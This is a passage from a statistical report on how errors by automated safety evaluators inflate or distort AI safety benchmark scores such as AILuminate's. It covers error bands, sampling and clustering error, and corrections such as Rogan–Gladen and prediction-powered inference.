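*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared models as safety evaluators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven existing safety datasets. Most items are prompts or statements, and many are deliberately tricky, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary benchmark responses. Some models flagged far too many items and others far too few. The table, calculated for this report, shows the scores that several of these models would produce if 5% of responses were actual violations and the same error rates applied.

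| Evaluator | a | b | Measured score at t = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, before the cap | 6.2% | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after the cap | 12.5% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Keyword filter, loosest | 56.7% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Keyword filter, strictest | 26.7% | 43.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.4% | 9.7% | 13.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.1% | 9.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8.7% | 18.6% | 22.2% |
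| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 84.8% | 85.2% |

Capping Claude's false alarms doubled its misses and brought the score much closer to the true 5%. But a score near the true rate doesn't prove that an evaluator is good. The loosest keyword filter also gives a score near 5%, even though it misses more than half of the violations, because it happens to produce about as many false alarms as misses at that rate. For a system that violates the policy 30% of the time, the same filter would give a score of about 15%.

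Switching to a better evaluator model can improve on both errors at once. GPT-5.4 mini misses far fewer harmful items than OLMo 2 and raises no more false alarms. The trade-off strictly holds only when adjusting a single model's threshold. Hu also compared four dedicated guard models with general-purpose ones. All four had false-unsafe rates below the general-purpose average of 32.9%, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

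### Catching violations or counting them

Ghosh and colleagues say they minimized false-safe verdicts because most systems they test have had safety training and mostly give safe responses, so the evaluator has to catch the violations that do occur.

That is a good reason to make a screening tool strict, but when the goal is to measure a rate, the rarity of violations is a reason against strictness. In the illustrative test, with its 600 violations and 11,400 acceptable responses, lowering the false-safe rate by one percentage point adds six correct unsafe verdicts, while raising the false-unsafe rate by one point adds 114 wrong ones. If only 2% of responses violate the policy, a one-point change in the false-unsafe rate (b) moves the score 49 times as much as a one-point change in the false-safe rate (a) (own arithmetic).

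Medical researchers know this problem well. Depression questionnaires have cut-offs chosen to find people who may need a proper assessment, but researchers sometimes report the share of people above the cut-off as the rate of depression. In *Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses based on screening tools*, Levis, Yan and colleagues (2019) calculated that if 5% of a population were depressed, one common questionnaire would put 29% of people above its lower standard cut-off and 10% above its higher one. They also reviewed 69 published meta-analyses and found average rates of 31% in those based on questionnaires or rating scales and 17% in those based on diagnostic interviews. The populations differed, so some of that gap may be real. But in all twelve meta-analyses that reported both a questionnaire-only rate and one from interviews or mixed methods, the questionnaire-only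 rate was higher.

The inflation is largest for the safest systems, which is a problem even if overstating a danger is usually better than understating it. With the illustrative evaluator, true unsafe rates of 2% and 30% become 4.84% and 30.6%, so the less safe system's rate appears about 6 times as high as the other's instead of 15 times. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference system to share the bias, which would offset much of it in the grades but not in the published percentages.

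The right strictness also depends on what happens after the verdict. Hu compares evaluators by a weighted sum of their errors, (1 − t)b + λta in this report's notation, where λ is how many times worse a missed violation is than a false alarm. At a true rate of 5%, if both errors are equally bad, the lenient OLMo 2 has a lower total than the stricter Qwen2.5 32B. Once a miss is about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm, the stricter model has the lower total (own arithmetic).

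Catching violations should take priority when someone will act on each verdict and a miss does serious harm, as with a filter that blocks weapons instructions or a search for failures that developers will examine and fix. Accurate counting should come first when the result is a percentage, a ranking or a grade. AILuminate publishes percentages and grades, so its official score should come from an evaluator with a very low false-unsafe rate, even if that evaluator misses more violations.

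An exception applies if the tester plans to correct the score afterwards. The correction divides by 1 − a − b, so a small divisor magnifies any error in the inputs. *QuaPy* (2021), a software package for estimating how common a class is, includes rules for picking a threshold that address this problem. One maximizes 1 − a − b and another makes a and b equal, and both can produce many more false alarms than an ordinary classifier would. A fairly high false-unsafe rate is tolerable if the tester knows it precisely and removes its effect. AILuminate, however, computes its grades from uncorrected counts.

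People could also check every unsafe verdict before it enters the score, but this takes a lot of reading. With the independent any-one ensemble and a true rate of 2%, reviewers would read 1,266 flagged responses for each tested system, confirm 239 of the 240 violations, and report 2.0% instead of 10.6% (own arithmetic). If the evaluators' errors were correlated as in the earlier example, reviewers would confirm about 225 violations and report 1.9%.

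## Computing a score's error band and comparing it with sampling error

A benchmark that publishes uncorrected counts can still show how much evaluator error might have changed them. Ghosh and colleagues, who developed AILuminate, describe an error band with an upper and a lower bound on the score. They compute the upper bound from the false-safe rate, since the score would have been higher if the evaluator had caught the violations it missed. They compute the lower bound from the false-unsafe rate, since the score would have been lower without the false alarms.

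They add that a band can span several grades and widens as systems get worse, "because false-unsafe responses are much more likely than false-safe responses". They give no formula, so "rate" could mean a share of the evaluator's verdicts or a share of a true class, and the two meanings can produce bands that behave in opposite ways.

### Two ways to draw the band

Suppose the evaluator's error rates are shares of its verdicts. In the illustrative test, it gives 912 unsafe verdicts, of which 342 (37.5%) are wrong, and 11,088 safe verdicts, of which 30 (0.27%) are wrong. Subtracting the 342 false alarms from the 912 unsafe verdicts leaves 570, or 4.75% of the 12,000 responses. Adding the 30 missed violations to the original 912 gives 942, or 7.85%. The measured score is 7.6%, the band runs from 4.75% to 7.85%, and the true violating rate is 5% (own arithmetic).

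With u for the wrong-unsafe share and w for the wrong-safe share, the formulas are:

lower bound = S(1 − u)

upper bound = S + (1 − S)w

width = w + S(u − w)

If u and w stay fixed and u is larger than w, the band widens as the score rises. This matches the developers' observation and their explanation for it.

Now suppose the rates are a and b, the shares of each true class, and the tester applies them directly to the score as if it were the true violating rate. The evaluator would then have missed a share a of S and wrongly flagged a share b of the rest:

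lower bound = S − b(1 − S)

upper bound = S + aS

width = b − S(b − a)

For the illustrative system this gives 4.83% to 7.98%, almost the same band as before. But when b is larger than a, this band narrows as the score rises.

A stricter evaluator, closer to how the developers describe theirs, shows the difference more clearly. The table uses invented rates of 2% for a and 10% for b. For the first band, the tester measures the shares of wrong verdicts once, on the system with a true rate of 5%, and reuses them for the other two systems (own arithmetic).

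| True violating rate | Measured score | Band from fixed shares of verdicts | Band from rates by true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.8% | 4.0% to 11.9% | 2.9% to 12.0% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 4.9% to 14.5% | 5.8% to 14.7% |
| 30% | 36.4% | 12.4% to 36.5% | 30.0% to 37.1% |

From the safest system to the least safe, the first band grows from about 8 points to 24, while the second shrinks from 9 points to 7. Only the first fits what Ghosh and colleagues wrote, so they probably used shares of verdicts, though this inference rests on one sentence. A cruder formula that multiplied the score by 1 − b and 1 + a would also give a widening band, but it would do so whichever error was more common, which would make the developers' reason irrelevant.

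If the inference is right, the band is flawed because it treats the wrong-unsafe share as fixed, when that share rises as systems get safer. In the table's first row, the band built from fixed shares starts at 4.0% and excludes the true violation rate of 2%. In the last row, it extends down to 12.4% for a system whose true rate is 30%.

The band from rates by true class treats an inflated score as the true rate, so it underestimates how many acceptable responses the evaluator could have flagged. Its lower bound is above the true rate in all three rows, though only slightly in the last.

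If the band were calculated from each system's actual number of errors, it would narrow from 9.8 points at a true rate of 2% to 7.6 points at 30% (own arithmetic). A less safe system gives fewer acceptable responses, so there are fewer false alarms to remove. The widening that Ghosh and colleagues report may therefore come from applying one wrong-unsafe share to every system. The widening could also be real, if the evaluator flags the acceptable responses of weaker systems more often. The developers haven't published the error counts needed to tell which explanation is right.

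### Why the band is lopsided

The illustrative band extends 2.85 percentage points below the measured score and only 0.25 points above it, because the evaluator made 342 false alarms and missed 30 violations. Each end of the band corrects for only one type of error, but finding the true rate requires both corrections: 912 − 342 + 30 = 600, or 5%. The upper end, 7.85%, would be the true rate only if all 912 unsafe verdicts were right, and the tester already knows from computing the lower end that 342 were wrong. The midpoint, 6.3%, isn't a sensible best guess either.

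The error band's width depends on how often the evaluator errs, not on how precisely the tester knows that error rate, so the band is not a confidence interval. A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies, but the error band has no such percentage. Labelling ten times as many validation responses would estimate the band's two ends more precisely, but narrowing the band requires a more accurate evaluator. A tester who knows the error rates well enough to draw a band can usually do better by computing a corrected score with its own confidence interval.

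The band shows how much a grade could depend on evaluator error. If the reference system's score of 4.84% were exact, the border between Good and Fair would be at 7.26%, inside the illustrative band. In practice, the same evaluator also inflates the reference system's score, so this comparison overstates the effect on the grade.

Buyers who look up a system's grade may not see an error band. In an appendix on ways the benchmark could mislead people, Ghosh and colleagues mark the prominent display of uncertainty estimates as adopted. But MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a results page from the Chinese demo, warns of "significant uncertainty" and lists its sources without giving an interval or a number.

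### Evaluator bias and the choice of prompts

The developers' claim that evaluator error is the largest source of uncertainty needs something to compare it with. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unlimited pool and gives the usual standard error for a score made up of yes-or-no results:

standard error = √(S(1 − S) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of prompts. For a score of 7.6% on 12,000 prompts, the 95% margin is about 0.5 percentage points either way. For a single hazard category with 1,000 prompts, it is about 1.6 points.

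The evaluator's net bias in the illustrative test is 2.6 points, about five times the overall margin and 1.6 times the category margin (own arithmetic). An ordinary 95% interval for the overall score would be narrow, from 7.1% to 8.1%, but well above the true rate of 5%.

Those numbers depend on an invented false-unsafe rate of 3%, so the table shows how high that rate must be before evaluator bias exceeds sampling error in tests of different sizes. It assumes a true violating rate of 5% and a false-safe rate of 5% (own arithmetic).

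| Prompts | Sampling margin at a score of 7.6% | Bias is larger once b passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.2 points | 6.8% |
| 1,000 (one category) | ±1.6 points | 1.9% |
| 12,000 (whole test) | ±0.5 points | 0.7% |
| 120,000 | ±0.15 points | 0.4% |

In this example, a false-unsafe rate of just 0.7% would be enough to make evaluator error larger than sampling error for an overall AILuminate score. Ghosh and colleagues call their evaluator's rate high, and 0.7% would be low for any of the evaluators in the previous section. Their ranking of evaluator error above sampling error is therefore very plausible for overall scores. It is less certain for category scores, particularly at the levels AILuminate reports. The English reference system scored between about 11% and 24% in the four categories listed earlier, which puts the sampling margin for each at 1.9 to 2.7 points. The evaluator's net bias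 in a category would have to exceed that margin to be the larger error.

The developers haven't published this comparison, or the error rates anyone else would need to make it. They say they focused on evaluator error because they expected it to be large relative to the other sources of error.

Adding prompts shrinks the sampling margin but not the bias, so the interval narrows around the wrong value. With the illustrative evaluator, bias exceeds sampling error at about 400 prompts (own arithmetic). Simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) show a related effect. An interval that omits the uncertainty from the choice of judge and prompt wording contains the true value less often as the number of items grows.

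Sampling error matters more for a very safe system with a nearly perfect evaluator. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean result by dividing the chance of seeing no violations under one violating rate by the chance under another. For 1,000 prompts, a clean result is only 1.65 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. For 12,000 prompts, it is about 400 times as likely (own arithmetic). An Excellent in one category would therefore be weak evidence that a system is comfortably below the 0.1% limit rather than right at it, even if every verdict were correct.

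Kaur's calculation uses the rate that the scoring rule produces, which includes false alarms. Sampling error is therefore the main obstacle to an Excellent grade only when the evaluator raises almost no false alarms.

### Related prompts

Miller's simple formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but AILuminate's prompts may not be. MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of a "seed" prompt, as long as the variants weren't essentially the same, and some prompts came from templates. A system that mishandles one variant will often mishandle the others, so ten variants of one seed provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

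Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the standard approximation for clusters of equal size:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

B is the number of items in each cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. It is 0 if items in the same cluster are no more alike than items from different clusters, and 1 if items in the same cluster always get the same result. The confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes it about 22.5% wider.

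Suppose a hazard category's 1,000 prompts come in families of five, with an intraclass correlation of 0.4. The design effect is 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6, so the category gives about the same precision as 385 independent prompts. Its margin of sampling error grows from 1.6 points to about 2.6, which is about equal to the illustrative evaluator's bias. In the overall score, sampling error would match that bias only if the design effect were about 30 (own arithmetic).

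Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for clustering on RACE-H and DROP, which ask several questions about each reading passage, and on MGSM, which poses the same maths problems in several languages. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is more heavily clustered, with about 45 questions built from each underlying rule. Its intraclass correlation averaged 0.896 and its design effect was about 40, which left an effective sample of about 130 questions. To show how large design effects can be in practice, the table applies each benchmark's clustering to a test of AILuminate's size with a measured score of 7.6% (own arithmetic).

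| Clustering as in | Margins multiply by | Overall margin | Category margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 1 | ±0.5 points | ±1.6 points |
| RACE-H | 1.10 | ±0.5 points | ±1.8 points |
| MGSM | 1.88 | ±0.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| DROP | 3.05 | ±1.4 points | ±5.0 points |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | about 6.3 | ±3 points | ±10 points |

Only clustering as heavy as *DiagnosticIQ*'s would make the overall margin larger than a bias of 2.6 points. AILuminate's clustering is probably much lighter, since three suppliers wrote the prompts and the rules excluded near-duplicates. But for a single category, even moderate clustering like MGSM's would make the margin larger than a bias of that size. None of these four benchmarks tests safety, so they give a range of possibilities rather than an estimate for AILuminate.

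MLCommons could narrow the range by publishing how many separate seeds and templates were used to make each category's prompts. In their appendix, Ghosh and colleagues name this kind of count as a remedy for benchmarks that enlarge their prompt sets with small variations, but in the paper itself they count prompts.

### Repeated responses

Response variation, the third source of uncertainty the developers name, is substantial for individual prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how often models switched between refusing and complying when given the same prompt again. The average flip rate was 7.8% at a low temperature (the setting that controls randomness in the output) and 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0. Judging a prompt by a single response misclassified nearly 8% of prompts. For prompt-model pairs that ever produced compliance, a user would typically need two attempts to get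 it.

That is worrying for anyone who relies on a system to refuse a particular request. It affects a benchmark's overall percentage much less, because some prompts happen to get a worse response than usual and others a better one, and these differences largely cancel out.

Miller's analysis also shows that when a system answers each prompt once, the ordinary standard error already includes response variation, so there is no extra error to add to the sampling margin. A score varies because prompts differ in how likely they are to draw a violation and because the response to each prompt is partly random, and the standard error covers both.

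Suppose a system always gets an unsafe verdict on 4% of prompts, gets an unsafe verdict half the time on another 7.2%, and never gets one on the rest. Its expected score is 4% + 3.6% = 7.6%. The total variance per prompt is 0.076 × 0.924, or about 0.070. The prompts whose verdicts vary contribute 0.072 × 0.25 = 0.018, about a quarter of the total. Running the same 12,000 prompts again would typically move the score by no more than about a quarter of a percentage point from its average (own arithmetic).

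Collecting several responses to each prompt reduces only that quarter of the variance. Two responses per prompt would cut the margin from 0.47 points to 0.44, and unlimited responses would cut it to 0.41. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the differences between prompts. Under AILuminate's rules, a model run at a lower temperature would also count as a different system under test.

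*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports that, on its test of work with office documents, variation in the systems' responses produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance between runs as the judges did. This appears to contradict the developers' ranking, but the judges' variance reflects only how much their scores change when they grade the same responses again. A judge that makes the same mistake every time adds no variance between runs, however large its bias.

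The distinction matters for AILuminate because its developers chose their ensemble partly for consistent results across runs. According to Messing, who is affiliated with MLCommons, the benchmark has used a deterministic evaluator since version 1.2. This evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same response, so its variance between runs is zero, but it can still flag acceptable responses. The developers ranked the sources of error for version 1.0, and that ranking may not hold for the newer evaluator.

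Asking a less consistent evaluator to vote several times wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten verdicts from the same model on the same item carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts. However many times a model votes, the effective number of independent verdicts can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts. At a correlation of 0.5, the lowest in those tests, that limit is two.

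### How much evaluators disagree

Messing's study comes closest to a published test of the developers' claim. Four chatbots, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, gave 141 usable responses to 36 of AILuminate's demonstration prompts. Three language models then judged each response using several wordings of the instructions, and Messing estimated how much of the uncertainty in the average score came from each source.

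| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Responses differ within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| The same judge changes its verdict when asked again | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve the choice of judge add up to 73%. Leaving out any one judge gives a total between 68% and 83%, so the result doesn't depend on a single unusual judge. Differences between responses, which include both the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers, account for much less.

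A judge's general strictness would account for an even larger share of the variance in the official test, because adding responses reduces the variance from individual responses but not the variance from strictness. If Messing's estimates held for 12,000 responses instead of 141, the individual responses and the judges' disagreements about them would together contribute less than 1% of the variance (own arithmetic).

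This supports the developers' ranking, with two reservations. The three judges are not AILuminate's official evaluator, and the study measures how much judges differ from each other, not how often they are wrong. Three judges could agree perfectly and still share a bias. Messing also makes this point, and says that finding the most accurate judge requires human labels or other trusted answers.

Large disagreements do at least prove that some evaluators are far off. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to evaluate six systems' responses to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Changing the judge's instructions moved a system's harmful rate by as much as 24.2 percentage points. Superficial rewording that was not intended to change the standard moved it by up to 20.1 points.

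If two versions of the same instructions give rates 20 points apart, at least one rate must be wrong by 10 points or more, while the sampling margin for 400 independent prompts is at most 4.9 points (own arithmetic). Shifts of this size are the largest the study found, so a typical one is smaller, and a fine-tuned evaluator like AILuminate's may be less sensitive to wording. The study had no human labels for the disputed responses, so it couldn't show which version was more accurate.

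Developers who submit a system to AILuminate can check the official evaluator themselves. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the online practice test uses the same private evaluator on about half of a full prompt set and shows how it classified individual prompts. MLCommons describes the practice result as a very close approximation to the official one. Close agreement between the two would show that the choice of prompts matters little, but it couldn't reveal evaluator bias, because both tests use the same evaluator. If people labelled a sample of the practice responses, the developer could estimate the evaluator's false-safe and false-unsafe rates and compare the resulting bias with the sampling margin for that system.

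## Correcting a score with human labels

The human labels behind an error band can also correct the score itself.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

The expected measured score is S = b + t(1 − a − b), and solving for t gives:

t = (S − b) ÷ (1 − a − b)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Subtracting b removes the score that a perfectly safe system would get. Each extra point of true violations raises the measured score by only 1 − a − b points, so the formula then divides by that amount. For the illustrative system, it gives (7.6% − 3%) ÷ 0.92 = 5%, the true rate.

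In practice, the tester has only estimates of a and b. If the tester estimated b from the validation sample at 4% instead of 3%, the corrected score would be 4.0%, and at 2% it would be 6.0%. A one-point error in b therefore moves the corrected score by about one point. The score is much less sensitive to errors in a. Doubling a from 5% to 10% raises the corrected score only to 5.3% (own arithmetic).

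### How wide the interval is

Lee and colleagues derive the variance of the corrected score. In this report's notation, with n benchmark responses, m₀ nonviolating validation labels and m₁ violating ones, it is:

variance = [S(1 − S)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] ÷ (1 − a − b)²

The three terms in the square brackets come from the sampling error in the measured score, the uncertainty in b and the uncertainty in a. Suppose the tester has 12,000 benchmark responses, 500 nonviolating labels and 100 violating ones. The uncertainty in b then accounts for 88% of the variance, sampling error for 10% and the uncertainty in a for 2%. The 95% interval runs from about 3.4% to 6.6% (own arithmetic). With the small-sample adjustment Lee and colleagues recommend, it runs from about 3.1% to 6.6%.

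That is more than three times as wide as the ordinary interval around the uncorrected score, but it contains the true rate.

Even unlimited prompts would shrink the margin only from 1.64 points to 1.56. Labelling more nonviolating responses would narrow it much further. With about 4,500 labelled, the uncertainty in b would fall to the size of the sampling error, and the interval would run from about 4.2% to 5.8% (own arithmetic).

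The split between the two kinds of label also matters, but it doesn't have to be exact. Lee and colleagues' rule, which uses the measured score, gave about nine nonviolating labels for each violating one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* derives a version that uses the true rate, which gives about fifteen to one for the illustrative system. With 600 labels, either split has a margin of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for an equal split (own arithmetic).

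These formulas do not account for the extra work of finding violating responses to label. In a random sample from the illustrative system, raters would have to read about 2,000 responses to find 100 violations. They could then report the share of violations among those 2,000 without using the evaluator. The margin would be about 0.96 points, smaller than the corrected score's margin with 500 and 100 labels. The 500-and-100 design therefore makes sense only if the violations can be obtained with less work, such as from an earlier validation exercise.

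### Whether the evaluator saves any labels

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compares the two uses of a labelling budget directly. Its label-efficiency ratio is the number of labels needed to estimate the true rate from human labels alone, divided by the number needed to reach the same precision through a corrected evaluator:

ratio = t(1 − t)(1 − a − b)² ÷ [t√(a(1 − a)) + (1 − t)√(b(1 − b))]²

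A value above 1 means that using the evaluator reduces the number of human labels needed. The formula assumes that automated verdicts are unlimited, labels are split in the best way and finding violations takes no effort, so real savings are smaller. The table applies the formula to the illustrative evaluator (own arithmetic).

| True violating rate | Label-efficiency ratio |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.56 |
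| 5% | 1.34 |
| 30% | 5.2 |

For the safest system, Rogan–Gladen correction needs nearly twice as many labels as simply having people label a random sample. The evaluator's false-unsafe rate is 3%, higher than the 2% rate the tester wants to measure, so most of the labels are needed to estimate how often the evaluator is wrong.

In the study's experiments, eight models checked one another's multiple-choice answers on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test. Only 6 of the 56 pairings had a ratio above 1, and the highest was 1.45. No pairing had a ratio above 1 on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly and still had a ratio of 0.25, so correcting its verdicts would take four times as many labels as ignoring them. An evaluator can easily reach high accuracy when one class dominates. For example, one that called every response safe would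 judge 95% of the illustrative system's responses correctly but would be useless for measuring its violations.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar check on seven judge models with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the judges was accurate enough for correction to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval. These tests didn't involve safety verdicts, which may be easier or harder to get right. Still, the results are a good reason to calculate the ratio before spending money on a validation sample.

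### Prediction-powered inference

Another method makes better use of the same labels when they come from a random sample of the tested system's own responses. The share of violations in that sample is already an unbiased estimate of t, but chance can make it too high or too low. The evaluator's verdicts help detect this because they cover both the sample and the whole test. If the evaluator flags a larger share of the sample than of the whole test, the sample's share of violations is probably too high.

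Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, adjusts the human average accordingly:

t = H + λ(S − S of the sample)

H is the share of the sample that raters label as violating, and λ sets how much the verdicts affect the estimate. The original method uses λ = 1. PPI++, a refinement, chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance.

Suppose raters label 600 random responses from the illustrative test and find 36 violations, or 6%. The evaluator flags 51 of the 600, or 8.5%, compared with 7.6% of the full set. Basic PPI subtracts this 0.9-point difference from 6%, which gives 5.1%. PPI++ first multiplies the difference by a weight, λ. The best λ is the share of unsafe verdicts that are right minus the share of safe verdicts that are wrong, which is 62.5% − 0.3%, or 0.62. Each extra unsafe verdict in the sample therefore corresponds to about 0.62 extra violations, and the estimate is 5.4%. Basic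 PPI is closer to the true rate in this draw, but PPI++ has smaller errors over many draws.

With 600 random labels, the 95% margin is about 1.7 points for human labels alone, 1.6 for Rogan–Gladen, 1.5 for basic PPI and 1.2 for PPI++. The PPI++ estimate is as precise as one from about 1,300 human labels without the evaluator (own arithmetic). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in this setting, unless the evaluator is perfect. It also proves that no standard method can be more precise than PPI++ in large samples when verdicts and labels are both binary. Rogan–Gladen is less precise because it uses the sample only to estimate a and b, and ignores the information about t in the sample's violations.

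Rogan–Gladen is better when the share of violations differs between the labelled responses and the test. Suppose human raters label 300 responses violating and 300 nonviolating, and the evaluator flags 49% of the 600. Basic PPI would correct the measured score from 7.6% to 8.6%, in the wrong direction, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 5% because a and b don't depend on the mix (own arithmetic). Lee and colleagues simulated a true rate of 50% in the test and 25% to 75% in the labelled data, and only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased among the five estimates they compared. PPI can also handle an enriched sample if the tester knows how likely each response was to enter it and weights the labels accordingly.

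When labels are very scarce, the estimates of a and b can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates t, a and b together and confines the two error rates to ranges that the labels support. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The gains are modest for the extra complexity. The paper reports average squared errors up to about 9% lower than those of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when the method also groups responses by the judge's confidence.

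### Simulations and tests on real data

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that wrongly rejected 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepted 30% of incorrect ones. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates of correct answers, from 0 to 100%, with 1,000 test items and 200 labelled items per run. At every rate, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the few rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

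They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred each of six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a random 10% of the votes to measure the judge's errors and repeated this 100 times. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 items, of which people labelled 1%, 5% or 10%, and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time within each class. All the corrected methods had roughly the right coverage, though Rogan–Gladen intervals were often too conservative when labels were few. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than basic PPI intervals. With the least accurate judges, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

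The paper's real-data test used Chatbot Arena votes on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair and a 10% labelled sample. The table shows results over 1,000 random splits, with widths in percentage points.

| Method | How often 90% intervals contained the true win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and pair | not comparable |
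| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| Basic PPI | slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | about 90% | 27 to 30 |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless, but this was a very hard test for Rogan–Gladen because each split had fewer than 50 labels and the judges' 1 − a − b was between 0.14 and 0.46. The two methods differ much less for an evaluator like the illustrative one, where 1 − a − b is 0.92. PPI++ is still the better default for a tester who can label a random sample of each system's responses.

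### Where correction fails

If a and b add up to nearly 100%, the evaluator flags violating and acceptable responses about equally often, and the score barely changes with the true rate. Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged most harmless items in Hu's tests, comes close to this. As the true rate rises from 0 to 100%, its measured score rises only from 84.8% to 92.3%. With 500 nonviolating and 100 violating labels, the corrected score for a system with a true rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 41 points either way (own arithmetic). PPI++ works better in this case because it gives a useless evaluator almost no weight and relies on the human average instead.

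A very safe system can get a negative corrected score. If its measured score is 2.5% and the estimate of b is 3%, the corrected score is about −0.5%. This will happen often, since a perfectly safe system would score below the estimate of b about half the time. The usual fix is to report zero. That zero is not strong evidence of safety, because with b estimated from 500 labels, the interval would extend up to about 1.7% (own arithmetic).

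*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test of whether a system's true rate is below a chosen limit. The test uses a and b to convert the limit into a measured score, then lowers that score to allow for sampling error and for uncertainty in a and b. A system passes only if its measured score is below this cut-off. With the illustrative evaluator, 500 and 100 labels, and a 5% risk of passing a system exactly at the limit, the cut-off is about 8.2% for a limit of 7% and about 7.3% for a limit of 6%. The tested system, with a score of 7.6%, would pass at the 7% limit but fail at the 6% limit, even though its true rate is 5% (own arithmetic).

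This method can't show that a system meets AILuminate's 0.1% limit for Excellent. The cut-off for the uncorrected score would be about 1.8%, but even a perfectly safe system would be expected to score 3%. More labels wouldn't be enough, because even if the tester knew b exactly, the corrected score of a perfectly safe system over 12,000 prompts would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, three times the limit (own arithmetic).

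The Rogan–Gladen correction is no help when an evaluator flags nothing. In one batch from *Catching One in Five*, the 2026 study of an ordering agent, the automated gate passed all 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With S at zero, the estimate is zero or negative whatever the false-safe rate is, as long as a and b add up to less than 100%. If independent human data had shown that the gate catches 20% of defective conversations, zero flags in 100 would imply a true rate below about 15% (own arithmetic). The gate flagged nothing partly because it was wrongly wired to react only to crashes and hard-coded checks, ignoring the judge's quality scores. In a larger set, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations.

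Error rates a and b measured on one system's responses can be used to correct another system's score only if the evaluator errs equally often on both. Reusing them is tempting because it avoids new labeling, but if the reused b is one point too low, the illustrative corrected score will be one point too high. With a weak evaluator whose 1 − a − b is 0.2, the same mistake would shift the score by nearly five points (own arithmetic).

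Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true scores differed by 5 points, using a judge that was poor at assessing one of them (1 − a − b = 0.3). When the judge was much better at assessing the other model, a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models had more bias and worse coverage than no correction. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to the intended level.

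Results were worse on real data. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One judge, Mistral Large, had a 1 − a − b of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead from this judge, in percentage points.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
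| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared rates made a wrong estimate much worse, and the resulting interval excluded the true lead by a wide margin. Only PPI++ identified the correct leader, but its interval also missed the true lead. On maths questions, where the judges were better and the models nearly tied, Rogan–Gladen with shared rates still gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points that didn't exist.

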